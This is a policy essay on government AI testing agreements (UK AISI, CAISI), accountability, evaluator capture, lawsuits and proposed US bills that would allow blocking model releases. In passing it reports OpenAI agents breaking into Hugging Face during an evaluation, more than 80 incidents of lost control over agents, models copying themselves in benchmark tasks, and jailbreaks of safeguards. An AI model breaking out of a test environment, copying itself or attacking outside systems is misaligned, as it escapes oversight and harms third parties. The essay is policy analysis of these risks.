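The case for secrecy is strong for test methods but much weaker for conclusions. UK AISI had already reported on the hacking abilities of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and developers publish many test scores in their system cards, so a CAISI report at the same level of detail would have given attackers little new information. NIST also describes CAISI's job as leading "unclassified evaluations", while the June order gave the classified benchmarking to other agencies. Officials could have let CAISI publish its conclusions and withhold its methods, as UK AISI does with jailbreaks.

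Security concerns also don't explain one gap in the reports on Chinese models. Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, complained in a letter to the Commerce Secretary that CAISI had reportedly stopped publishing results on propaganda and censorship in those models. It is hard to see how such results would help a hacker. Under the administration's own AI Action Plan, CAISI was supposed to do that research and publish the results as appropriate. Khanna (2026) argued that the omission left the government less able to judge a risk it had said it cared about.

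### Questions from Congress

Like Budd and Khanna, five Democratic senators, including Adam Schiff and Mark Warner, asked who was in charge. Their 3 August letter to six senior officials, the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (U.S. Senate, 2026), contains nine questions. The senators asked which agencies evaluate a model's risks and which decide to restrict it, and named CAISI among those whose role was unclear. They also asked whether independent experts could take part in the government's benchmarking, and how a company could rebut a finding.

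The senators' main worry was commercial as well as strategic. They wrote that some customers will choose Chinese models if they can't predict when Washington will cut off an American one. They proposed an unclassified reply, with a classified annex if necessary. That format would also be sensible for CAISI's own reports.

Khanna asked why, as reported, CAISI's directors had been removed, its assessments had been blocked, and information about its testing agreements had disappeared. Transformer reported that in May the Commerce Department took down, without explanation, the part of its website describing the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, which the government had announced that same month. The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about CAISI in November, and its framework for reviewing models remained secret.

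### Two directors in three months

In April 2026, the administration chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had most recently worked at Anthropic, to lead CAISI. The White House removed him after four days. The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026) noted that Anthropic was then in dispute with the administration after refusing the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology. Transformer attributes the removal partly to hostility towards the company.

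It is fair to worry about a tester who has just left one of the companies being tested. But most people with the skills to run these evaluations have worked for a developer, and conflict-of-interest rules can address the problem more precisely than a dismissal. If the administration's quarrel with Anthropic was the reason for the dismissal, the next director has reason to fear losing the job over a former employer's politics.

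Chris Fall replaced Burns and resigned on 20 July. A Commerce official told Axios that the appointment had always been temporary, and the department expected to announce a new director within weeks. Khanna, citing press reports, wrote that the White House had forced Fall out as well. Commerce's account is less convincing because nearly 16 weeks later Arvind Raman, the head of NIST, was still doing Fall's old job as well as his own.

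The turnover does not seem to have stopped the testing. Two sources told Transformer that CAISI was continuing its evaluations as before, and it still had respected specialists, including Paul Christiano, who had led alignment work on language models at OpenAI. It had much less success getting anyone to act on the results. In June, CAISI apparently tested Anthropic's model days before the shutdown, and Fall was reportedly briefed on its capabilities, but Transformer found little sign that the evaluations affected the decision, in which the influential people were those the President listened to.

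Transformer also described CAISI as only peripherally involved in holding back and then clearing GPT-5.6, while The Next Web had reported that the review went through CAISI. Both could be true if CAISI did the technical work and others made the decision.

### Closer to the President

In November the Associated Press reported that, according to two former officials, staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, although the centre formally belongs to the Commerce Department. Critics quoted in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) feared that politics would influence decisions on matters such as biological weapons, and that officials might alter or tone down findings to please the industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists said she hoped nonpartisan or bipartisan technical experts could do this work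 for the public.

Others told the Associated Press that being closer to the President could bring the centre prominence and perhaps money. The events of June partly support them, since CAISI had test results when the administration shut down Fable 5 but too little influence for the results to affect the decision. CAISI is also short of money. Besides its $10 million annual allocation, it had a $10 million loan spread over two years, according to Transformer, so it could spend about $15 million in 2026. A bill in the House would raise its funding to $20 million. UK AISI has almost six times CAISI's current funding and more than three times its staff.

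The British institute also shows that testers can be close to a head of government and still publish their findings. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the Prime Minister's AI adviser, and it works with the National Cyber Security Centre. Yet it publishes results that embarrass developers, including ones whose goodwill it needs. Being close to government has probably helped it, because ministers hear its warnings directly and, in October, a minister argued in Washington for its access.

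CAISI's position differs in two ways. White House officials have already stopped it from publishing, so a closer relationship would give more influence to the people who imposed the restriction. The new arrangement is also informal. With a formal reporting line, Congress could ask who received a finding, who changed it and on what authority, but an informal request to tone a finding down may leave no record.

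There is no public evidence that anyone has altered a CAISI finding, but so few of its findings on American models are public that an alteration would very likely go unnoticed. The promised benefits should be easier to see: a permanent director, a larger budget, and evidence that officials have used its test results. In early November the centre still had no permanent director, and its annual allocation remained $10 million.

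## Do the agreements make developers accountable or only lend them legitimacy?

The agreements alone do not make developers accountable, because a developer that ignores a finding breaks no published rule and faces no penalty from the testers. In Britain, the agreements subject developers to expert scrutiny and occasional bad publicity. In the United States, developers have good reason to fear the government because of export-control law rather than the agreements. The public there learns about most test results from the companies.

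### Accountability and legitimacy

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Mark Bovens's 2007 article about the European Union, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A forum can be a person, such as a minister, or a body, such as a court, parliament or audit office.

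Some scholars would leave consequences out of the definition of accountability. Bovens includes them because without the possibility of a sanction, an actor is only handing over information. But he counts bad publicity as well as fines, and the consequences can come from a body other than the forum. Many audit offices can expose waste but can't order anyone to stop it, so they rely on parliament to put pressure on the minister. An institute without a veto could hold developers to account in the same way if somebody else acted on its findings.

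In *Two Concepts of Accountability*, Bovens also distinguishes accountability as a virtue from accountability as a mechanism. A developer that invites testers in and publishes their unflattering results shows the virtue, but the mechanism exists only if someone can hold the developer to account when it doesn't want to cooperate.

Legitimacy is the belief, among the people a company depends on, that the company behaves properly. A company can gain legitimacy without answering any questions, for example by associating with a respected public body. It can also earn legitimacy, as a restaurant does when it passes a hygiene inspection. The restaurant's certificate gives customers good reason to feel reassured because the inspector could have refused to issue it.

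### Which conditions the agreements meet

| Bovens's condition | UK AISI | CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| There is an actor and a forum | Yes | Yes |
| The actor has an obligation to come forward | No, the published memoranda are non-binding | None in the published summaries, but Anthropic made promises in June 2026 under threat of a new licence requirement |
| The actor must explain and justify its conduct | Developers explain their safeguards but need not justify a launch | The same, as far as the summaries show |
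| The forum can ask questions | Yes, while the developer cooperates | Yes, while the developer cooperates |
| The forum can pass judgement | Yes, and it publishes some findings | Yes, but it is not known to have published any on an American model since June 2026 |
| The actor may face consequences | Mainly bad publicity | Little publicity, but the Commerce Department can restrict a model |

The agreements are weakest on obligation. Bovens accepts informal and self-imposed obligations, such as voluntary audits, so a non-binding memorandum could count. But the actor must feel obliged to come forward and must not be free to give whatever account it likes. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without first showing it to UK AISI, and Meta has no published agreement with either institute. No published term required either company to explain why.

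The tests also examine the model, not the company's decision to release it, which is the conduct that most needs justifying. OpenAI gave its reasons for launching GPT-5.5 in a public system card. Bovens doesn't count information given to the general public as accountability unless a specific forum can question it and respond. UK AISI could comment afterwards, but OpenAI had no duty to defend its decision to the institute.

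A forum also needs a standard to judge by. According to MLex's *UK AI bill must address who defines AI safety, think tank says* (2025), the Ada Lovelace Institute wanted any British AI law to settle who decides what "safe AI" means. Without such a law, testers might try to hold developers to their own safety policies, but that would be difficult. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' policies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Most used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development. A company that has promised only to consider a pause can launch without breaking its promise. The scores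 cover only written policies, so a company may behave better or worse than its score suggests.

Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, applied Bovens's account to six systems for governing AI, using four grades (strong, adequate, strained and failing). Rost graded UK AISI's accountability as adequate and that of the developers' voluntary commitments as failing. "Adequate" seems too generous if the question is whether developers answer to the institute, because Rost's evidence includes published reports and parliamentary scrutiny, which mostly help the public hold UK AISI itself to account. Rost separately graded the institute's power to correct or stop a model as failing. These are one analyst's judgements, as Rost acknowledges, and others could grade the same evidence differently.

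### What "tested by the government" tells a customer

Testing can reassure people too much. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 30 of every 100 new models have a serious flaw and government testers find 27 of them. If only models that passed could carry a government label, 73 would carry it, and 3 of those, or about 4%, would be flawed.

Under the agreements, any developer whose model an institute examined can truthfully say so, whatever the institute found. If developers fixed nothing, all 100 models would be "tested" and 30 of them would be flawed. A customer who took "tested" to mean "passed" would underestimate the risk of a flaw by a factor of about seven.

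Developers do repair some flaws. If they fixed two-thirds of the 27 that testers found, 12 flawed models would remain. Voluntary testing would then have cut the risk by more than half, but the customer would still be accepting a 12% risk while believing it was 4%.

The Ada Lovelace Institute warned in 2024 of a "bait-and-switch", in which the version a government tests differs from the one that ends up in products. There is no public evidence that a developer has deliberately misled either government institute in this way. Many of the evaluators the Ada Lovelace Institute interviewed also thought that current testing practices served companies better than the public or regulators.

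Developers cite government tests when they need credibility. Google cited UK AISI's checks when it defended its handling of Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Anthropic repeated CAISI's praise of Fable 5's safeguards. But OpenAI and Anthropic have also reported UK AISI's successful jailbreaks in their system cards, which they would have left out if they only wanted to reassure people.

Developers clearly use government testing to build trust, but nobody seems to have measured whether it makes customers or legislators trust a model more.

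### Audits that reassure, and testers who depend on access

The testing agreements can be compared with earlier voluntary commitments that 16 AI companies made to the White House in 2023 and 2024. These included having outsiders test their models by attacking them and sharing information about risks with governments. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and checked them against evidence each company had published by the end of 2024. OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The average was 53% overall but only 17% for protecting model weights, where 11 companies scored zero.

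Nobody had set up a way to monitor whether the companies kept these promises. Wang and colleagues warned that a public commitment can give the illusion of significant action when a company has changed nothing. Their scores measure disclosure, so a company that kept its promises without disclosing it would also score badly. OpenAI's result suggests that a voluntary promise need not be empty, though OpenAI may already have been doing some of what it promised.

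Audits can also fail when auditors depend on the companies they audit. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) calls this "evaluator capture". An evaluator earns its revenue from the companies it evaluates, and its findings become less useful to everyone else. The paper compares this with the large accounting firms and with credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond issuers paid for the ratings. In the paper's simulated market, one developer got early information about an evaluator's scoring and extra places on its leaderboard. That developer gained about eight percentage points of market share while its investment in safety fell slightly. The result depends on the simulation's rules, and neither institute's testing agreements involve a leaderboard, but it illustrates how a close relationship with an evaluator could help a company that hasn't become any safer.

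Taxpayers fund both institutes, so this kind of capture doesn't apply directly, but the institutes depend on developers for access. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), assessors who want to see a company's next model may feel pressure to soften a conclusion or leave it out. Other fields reduce this pressure with mandatory audits, standard terms and regulators, none of which the testing agreements provide.

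Outside researchers face a harsher version of the problem. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) describes how developers decide who gets access and in what form, and how researchers who probe a model risk losing their access or facing legal threats. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) cites research finding that companies discourage safety work by implicitly threatening to ban people who expose flaws. A company would find it harder to treat a government this way. If OpenAI shut out UK AISI over a bad report, it would have to explain itself to ministers who might buy its products for public services.

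UK AISI has published unfavourable findings about both OpenAI and Anthropic, so there is little evidence that developers have captured it. However, outsiders would not know if the institute had softened a finding in private.

The institute's help to developers creates another conflict. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) reports that participants at a 2026 workshop agreed that the same organisation should not provide services to developers and later audit them. UK AISI comes close to doing both. In 2025 it spent months helping OpenAI strengthen its safeguards and then assessed the result. Testers who helped strengthen safeguards may be inclined to judge them favourably, but they also know best how to attack them. UK AISI's testers reported that they could still break OpenAI's safeguards.

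Private evaluators may soon have similar difficulties. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies with access similar to an employee's. By November, disputes over publishing the findings were threatening the evaluators' independence, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026). More access makes tests better, but evaluators also lose more if a developer withdraws it.

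### OpenAI's offers to Washington and California

OpenAI's lobbying in 2025 is the best evidence that an agreement to cooperate can benefit a company whatever the tests find. In March, its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane (2025), sent the White House proposals for the AI Action Plan. He suggested a "purely voluntary and optional" partnership, overseen by the Commerce Department and perhaps built on the institute that later became CAISI. The government would learn about AI risks, test models and share classified intelligence about threats.

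Participating companies would get protection from liability and an easier path to government contracts. The protection would include preemption, meaning that federal law would override state rules on the security of frontier models. Lehane acknowledged that this would take an act of Congress. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s Preemption Request Highlights State Laws’ Downsides* described the proposal as voluntary data sharing in exchange for relief from 781 state AI bills introduced that year.

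OpenAI made a more specific request in August. Lehane (2025), in *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, asked Governor Gavin Newsom to have California treat developers as compliant with its requirements if they either signed a parallel framework, such as the European Union's code of practice for AI, or entered into a "safety-oriented agreement" with a relevant federal agency. He named CAISI, with which OpenAI already had an agreement.

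Under Lehane's proposal, a developer could have gained legal relief just by signing an agreement. The relief did not depend on whether CAISI had tested a particular model, what it had found or whether the developer had fixed anything. OpenAI would have qualified even though, as far as the public knows, its agreement let it ignore every finding.

Lehane had a reasonable argument about testing itself. Federal agencies have secret information and national security expertise that a state lacks, and California would waste effort by duplicating their work. But state rules can cover much more than testing. In *The Safe Harbor Trap*, the blogger nomadsvagabonds objected that the letter treated voluntary work with CAISI as equivalent to regulatory compliance. SB 53, the California bill then under discussion, required developers to publish their safety policies, which a confidential test can't replace.

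SB 53 became law with duties and penalties, including fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own published policy. OpenAI had spent that summer fixing flaws that government testers found. Its cooperation was useful for both safety and lobbying.

OpenAI has since changed its position considerably. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) reproduces and annotates the company's June 2026 blueprint for a federal law. The law would make CAISI's evaluation mandatory for the most capable models once the agency had enough staff and expertise, and developers would have to publish the findings and their response. OpenAI had asked for liability protection in 2025, but it now opposed "blanket safe harbors" from responsibility for severe harms.

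In September, Lehane (2026) wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that voluntary commitments were not enough. He endorsed four more California bills, including one on the independence and accountability of AI auditors, and said OpenAI had declined to endorse some of them before.

The blueprint would still have Congress override state laws on the same frontier risks, but now in return for binding duties. Khan, of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, warned that Congress could cancel working state laws years before CAISI had the methods to replace them. She also worried that developers would help write those methods. If they did so without safeguards such as publication and independent validation, the government would lend its credibility to the industry's preferences.

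### What voluntary testing has achieved

The repairs that OpenAI and Anthropic made in 2025 are the best answer to the charge that testing only improves a developer's image. There is good evidence that the companies made these repairs, but weaker evidence of how well each one held up. The repairs also show that the Ada Lovelace Institute went too far in 2024 when it argued that testing is meaningful only if regulators have the legal power to approve products before they go on sale.

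Governments also learned things they could not have learned from company announcements. The UK government argued when it set up the institute that it couldn't make good policy on AI without understanding the technology better. Within about a year, UK AISI reported that it had one of the world's largest safety evaluation teams and had carried out several pre-release tests. Ministers' use of its work is better evidence than the institute's own description. They used its tests of Mythos to warn businesses, and the Prime Minister cited its advice when he called for international limits. An early warning like this is useful even if the developer changes nothing.

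Other people benefit when the testers publish. In May 2026 UK AISI agreed to share research findings with its Australian counterpart, and in June it released parts of the research software behind its evaluations, adding to Inspect, its free testing toolkit. Even critics use UK AISI's results. Rost relied on its published figures to describe what frontier models can do, including copying themselves in more than 60% of attempts on benchmark tasks. CAISI's reports on Chinese models also help American companies that are considering those models.

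Defenders of the agreements can also argue that developers tell testers more when the testers can't block a product. A company that expects free expert help has reason to point out where its safeguards might be weak, while one facing a possible ban has reason to disclose only what the law requires and have lawyers check every answer. In 2025, OpenAI gave UK AISI internal policy documents that a regulator might have struggled to obtain.

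This argument is plausible but hard to test, because no institute with a veto has examined the same companies. Medical devices are a partial counterexample. American manufacturers must show the Food and Drug Administration evidence that a device is safe and effective before they can sell it, and Rost graded that system's accountability as strong. Anthropic's promises also became more generous after the government took its models offline. Compulsion can clearly make companies hand over information, but it may be less effective at getting them to give testers the informal help they need while looking for a jailbreak.

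Developers lend the institutes their staff and unreleased models, and in return they get expert advice and a reputation for openness. Giving them some legitimacy in exchange for this help may be fair. The exchange works for the public if a bad result damages that reputation, which can happen only if somebody publishes bad results as well as good ones.

### Subpoenas and lawsuits

Since the testers can't impose consequences, it matters whether anyone else can. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, confirmed in October 2026 that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations. *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, from CBS News, reported that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents and safeguards, among other things. Later that month, Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding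 AI safety probe* reported that the agency had also demanded testimony from executives. Unlike the testing agreements, a subpoena legally obliges a company to answer questions.

California went further on 16 November, when its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July attack in which the company's agents broke into Hugging Face. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the suit is based on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on public nuisance, which concerns interference with rights that a community shares. Bonta wants civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants, the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations, and court orders to stop the practices. The orders could matter more to OpenAI than the penalties, depending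 on how many violations a court counts.

The complaint also suggests that voluntary disclosure can leave out a lot. OpenAI allegedly told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had disclosed only 27 to the public. If both figures use the same definition of an incident, OpenAI had publicly disclosed at most a third of them. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem every major AI lab had identified. He also said OpenAI had made an "extensive and transparent effort" since the attack, including publishing technical and independent reports (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

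Government test results could be useful evidence in a case like this. Huo (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, reports that the state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", and Bonta alleges that OpenAI's promises about safety were deceptive. A dated warning from UK AISI or CAISI could help show what a developer knew when it launched a model or made a promise. OpenAI disclosed that UK AISI could not verify GPT-5.5's repaired safeguards, so it would be hard to accuse the company of deception on that point. If OpenAI had instead told customers that government testers had confirmed the safeguards, UK AISI's report would have contradicted it.

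Developers could also use test results in their defence. In February 2026 Fortune (2026) reported a watchdog's claim that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without certain safeguards. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were required only for models with long-range autonomy, which this model had not shown in the tests described in its system card. It also acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests. The tests and expert judgements were the company's own, and a court would probably have found the same result more convincing if it had come from a government test.

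So far, press accounts of the California case describe evidence from OpenAI's own reports and its answers to investigators, but none from either institute. Investigators could demand a developer's copy of a test report, but they might not get it if it contained classified material. A California court would probably also struggle to make a British government body testify. If test reports became common evidence against developers, companies would have a reason to ask testers for less in writing, which would weaken the case that voluntary testers learn more.

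Lawsuits can cover subjects the institutes barely test. In a June 2026 complaint over harms including addiction among minors, the Florida Department of Legal Affairs accuses OpenAI of deceptive practices and seeks to hold Sam Altman personally liable. Such lawsuits come after the alleged harm, and courts have yet to decide whether the claims are valid. But a developer that expects to defend a launch in court may be more careful before release, and a worrying test result gives its lawyers a specific risk to consider.

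### Different answers for Britain and the United States

In Britain the agreements produce real scrutiny but only weak accountability. UK AISI can question developers while they cooperate, and it has published judgements that were unwelcome to them. Bad publicity counts as a consequence under Bovens's definition of accountability, but it didn't stop the launch of GPT-5.5 or Fable 5. The institute also can't rely on a more powerful body, as an audit office relies on parliament, because British ministers have no power over a release either.

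Developers have at least partly earned the legitimacy they gain from British testing, since readers can sometimes check a company's account against UK AISI's. They would earn it more fully if the public knew when they refused access. Rost points out that no mechanism requires anyone to report a refusal to Parliament or the public, and ministers decline to say which models the institute has. The government could require the institute to report refusals without gaining new power over the companies.

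American developers face much more serious consequences, but these have little visible connection to CAISI's findings. Anthropic's position since June 2026 nearly meets Bovens's definition. The company has made commitments to the government, CAISI can test its models, and the Commerce Department has threatened to restrict those models again if Anthropic breaks its commitments. That makes Anthropic answerable to the administration, which has published neither CAISI's assessment of the safeguards nor a standard for its own decisions.

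For the American public, the agreements currently do more to lend developers legitimacy than to hold them to account. A company can announce that CAISI tested its model and approved of its safeguards, and outsiders can't check whether the agency had reservations. The FTC and California can legally compel companies to answer questions, but they are investigating what companies have already done.

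## What would a power to block releases add, and what would it cost?

A legal power to block releases would let a government hold back a model when test results were worrying or testing was unfinished and the developer still wanted to launch. It would also delay some models that turn out to be harmless, and officials could misuse it. The US government has already taken a model offline without such a law, so a US statute would mainly add limits, such as written reasons, a deadline and a right of appeal. British ministers can't stop a release, so a British statute would have to create the power first.

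### Three bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that were before Congress or in draft in early December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None is law. The bills differ mainly in whether a developer needs permission to release a model.

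The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model in an emergency. It would also require the largest developers to hire a licensed private assessor, called an independent verification organisation. *Congress moves at tech pace* reports that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill on 23 July with four cosponsors. They had published a much longer discussion draft seven weeks earlier. Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version.

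Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Schiff introduced it on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues describe it as a full licensing regime that would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before any deployment, even internal. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs said in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) that the bill would include due process for developers, civil penalties, and emergency authority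 limited to "a serious and immediate danger".

| Question | FRONTIER (July text) | MONITOR | SAFE AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | Commerce Secretary | New regulator in the Commerce Department | Commerce Secretary |
| On what evidence? | A written finding of imminent catastrophic risk, or a preliminary one for the first 45 days | Assessments by private verification organisations | Tests by government evaluators, against government standards |
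| Within what time? | 45 days, then 90 days at a time | Not given by Hashim and colleagues | Not given by Hashim and colleagues |
| With what appeal? | A hearing at the Commerce Department, then a federal court | Not given by Hashim and colleagues | "Due process" promised |
| What if the result is inconclusive? | The developer can release | No approval, so no release | Unclear |

The SAFE AI entry in the last row is unclear because the bill's two main rules have different implications for an unfinished test. If a model must meet a standard, it should not be released until the test is finished, but if the Secretary must judge that a model is dangerous, an unfinished test makes it harder to justify blocking the release.

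Members of Congress have proposed other decision-makers. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes a bill sponsored by Representative Ted Lieu that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies. In September, Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that combined a power to block unsafe models with a legal duty of care for AI companies, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

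The Senate draft would also have overridden state AI laws. The July version of FRONTIER was narrower in this respect. *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress’s Best*, a favourable account from Policy Gradients, explains that the bill would override new state laws on auditing, incident reporting and risk disclosure for frontier models. By December, none of the three main bills overrode stronger state laws, so supporters of a federal power to block releases no longer had to give up those laws to get it.

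### Why the default matters

Tests before release are often unfinished or too small to show whether a model is too dangerous to release. Whether a law allows or blocks release by default in those cases may therefore matter more than the level of danger it sets for blocking a model.

Suppose that holding a model for a month costs $50 million, including what customers lose by waiting, and that a harmful release would cost $10 billion. If the chance that the release does harm is *p*, releasing now has an expected cost of *p* × $10 billion. Holding the model is cheaper if *p* is above 0.5%, because the expected cost of releasing it is then more than $50 million.

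A small test can't rule out a risk that low, even if the model never fails. Twenty runs without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of nearly 14%, and testers would need about 600 to exclude a rate of 0.5% with 95% confidence. Even 600 might not be enough, because the chance that a release does harm also depends on who uses the model and what defences they meet.

On launch day, then, there may be too little evidence to prove whether the risk is above or below 0.5%. The outcome will then depend on who has the burden of proof. With the same evidence, the model will go on sale if officials have to show that the risk is above 0.5%, but it will be held back if the developer has to show that the risk is below that level.

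These numbers are illustrative. If the harm were 20 times the cost of delay instead of 200 times, the threshold would be 5%. The rule also assumes that a delay prevents the harm, which requires testers to find the problem in that time and the developer to fix it. With the original ratio of 200, if that happened one time in four, holding the release would be worth it only when *p* was above 2%. Critics dispute such estimates altogether because there is no record of catastrophic releases from which to calculate the probability or size of the harm. Delay can also do harm beyond lost sales. OpenAI complained during the GPT-5.6 preview that the process was keeping its best tools from people who defend computer systems.

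FRONTIER also requires a similar judgment. A private assessor has to decide whether a developer has reduced risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each, but an unfavourable finding doesn't block release. The July text penalises a developer that refuses to hire an assessor, denies it access or ignores its report. The assessor has to refer a model to the Commerce Secretary only if the danger is imminent. A developer could therefore keep selling a model after an assessor found that its risks outweighed its benefits, while describing the changes it intended to make.

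### How an emergency order would work

The fullest published procedure is in the July text, which the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan released as *The FRONTIER Act* (2026). It covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will contribute materially to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The Secretary would act in stages:

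1. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination that a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The developer normally gets a warning and a chance to fix the problem. If there is no time for that, the Secretary has to explain why in writing.
2. A provisional order takes effect when the developer receives it and lasts 45 days at most. The developer has 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary has to decide within 30 days of the request. At the hearing the Secretary must share the information behind the order and show that adequate evidence supports it.
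3. To continue the restriction, the Secretary issues a final order with a written finding. It lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only by making a new finding on the facts at that time. The developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington.

A developer that broke an order could face a penalty of up to $10 million a day. If the Secretary couldn't make the finding within 45 days, the order would lapse and the Secretary could not issue another provisional order on the same facts, so the model would go back on sale.

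The procedure has some weak points. The Secretary must prepare a technical assessment before issuing a final order, but only if the Secretary has already published methods for doing so. The new Under Secretary for AI Security, who would run the regime, must be consulted but can't block an order. Courts could hear only constitutional challenges to a provisional order until a final one followed, so an order that lapsed after 45 days might never come before a judge.

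The Fable 5 shutdown, which kept the model offline for 19 days, shows what difference this would make. Even if Anthropic had requested a hearing on the first evening, the model would have been back before the decision was due, so the appeal would probably have been useless. The earlier steps might have helped more. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick would have had to offer Anthropic time to fix the jailbreak or explain why he couldn't, describe the danger, list the conditions for lifting the order, and send Congress a copy of the order within three days.

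Lutnick would also have needed stronger grounds. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan explains that help with a cyber weapon counts as a catastrophic risk only if the help isn't otherwise publicly available. Anthropic reported that eight other models could write the one exploit that Amazon's researchers had obtained.

The July text would bar any federal official, including the President, from using any other route to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. That would rule out much of what happened in June, but perhaps not all of it. Lutnick's letter relied on the danger that foreign military intelligence services would get the models, and a future Secretary could argue that this is a different ground.

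Officials apparently wanted to hold GPT-5.6 while they examined it. FRONTIER's emergency power would also not have allowed that, because they would first have had to determine that the danger was imminent. MONITOR's approval requirement would allow such a hold, and SAFE AI's tests before deployment probably would too.

### What Anthropic has asked for

On the day it had to suspend access to Fable 5, Anthropic called for a statutory power to block unsafe deployments. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* says the process should be "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The company objected that Lutnick's letter gave no specific details of the security concern and that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a jailbreak.

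Anthropic also warned that if the whole industry had to recall models over a single narrow jailbreak, new releases would essentially stop, because perfect resistance to jailbreaks doesn't appear possible yet. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, but UK AISI's record of breaking every system it tested supports the point. A law that blocked any model with a jailbreak would block every release, so the law has to specify how serious a jailbreak must be to justify blocking one.

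In October Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged it much weaker than FRONTIER and argued that it could make stopping a dangerous model legally harder than it is today. A statute can do this by removing the government's other powers and setting strict conditions for using the one that remains. The July version of FRONTIER carries some of the same risk because it bars other routes.

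Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and a government power to block risky training. He opposes a general pause but suggested a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company uses a much stronger model to help build the next one.

Amodei's plan would apply earlier than a power to block releases. That makes sense after the incidents of 2026, because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation rather than after a launch. SAFE AI has a similar provision, according to Hashim and colleagues, under which CAISI could require a company to limit how fast its models' capabilities grow and to keep a specified level of human oversight, which could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research.

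Much of SAFE AI and FRONTIER could take effect slowly compared with the pace of new models. In 2026 OpenAI went from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6 in five months. The Commerce Secretary would get SAFE AI's emergency power almost immediately, but most of the bill's other measures would start only after 18 months. FRONTIER's private assessments could take as long to start, since officials would have 180 days to write the licensing rules and developers would have up to a year after the first suitable licence to hire an assessor.

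### Objections and replies

If a bad test result can block a launch, the developer has a reason to show testers as little as possible. The Fable 5 ban could strengthen that reason, but after the ban Anthropic promised government testers more help, so the threat of a block can also make a company more forthcoming.

A developer's willingness to report a problem probably depends largely on whether it would then get a ban or time to make repairs. FRONTIER's warning step would usually provide that time. Its penalties of up to $1 million a day for refusing access would help an assessor get documents and working models, but they wouldn't make engineers volunteer where the safeguards are weakest. The summary of the July bill from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists no whistleblower protection, so an employee who reported a hidden weakness might be taking a risk.

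The institutes may also be too small. OpenAI's blueprint of June 2026 would make CAISI's evaluation compulsory but let a developer release its model if the agency missed the deadline. Khan pointed out that such a requirement would constrain developers only as far as CAISI had the capacity to test their models. A shortage of staff would make the test a formality if models could be released at a deadline, and would delay harmless models if the law held them until testing was finished.

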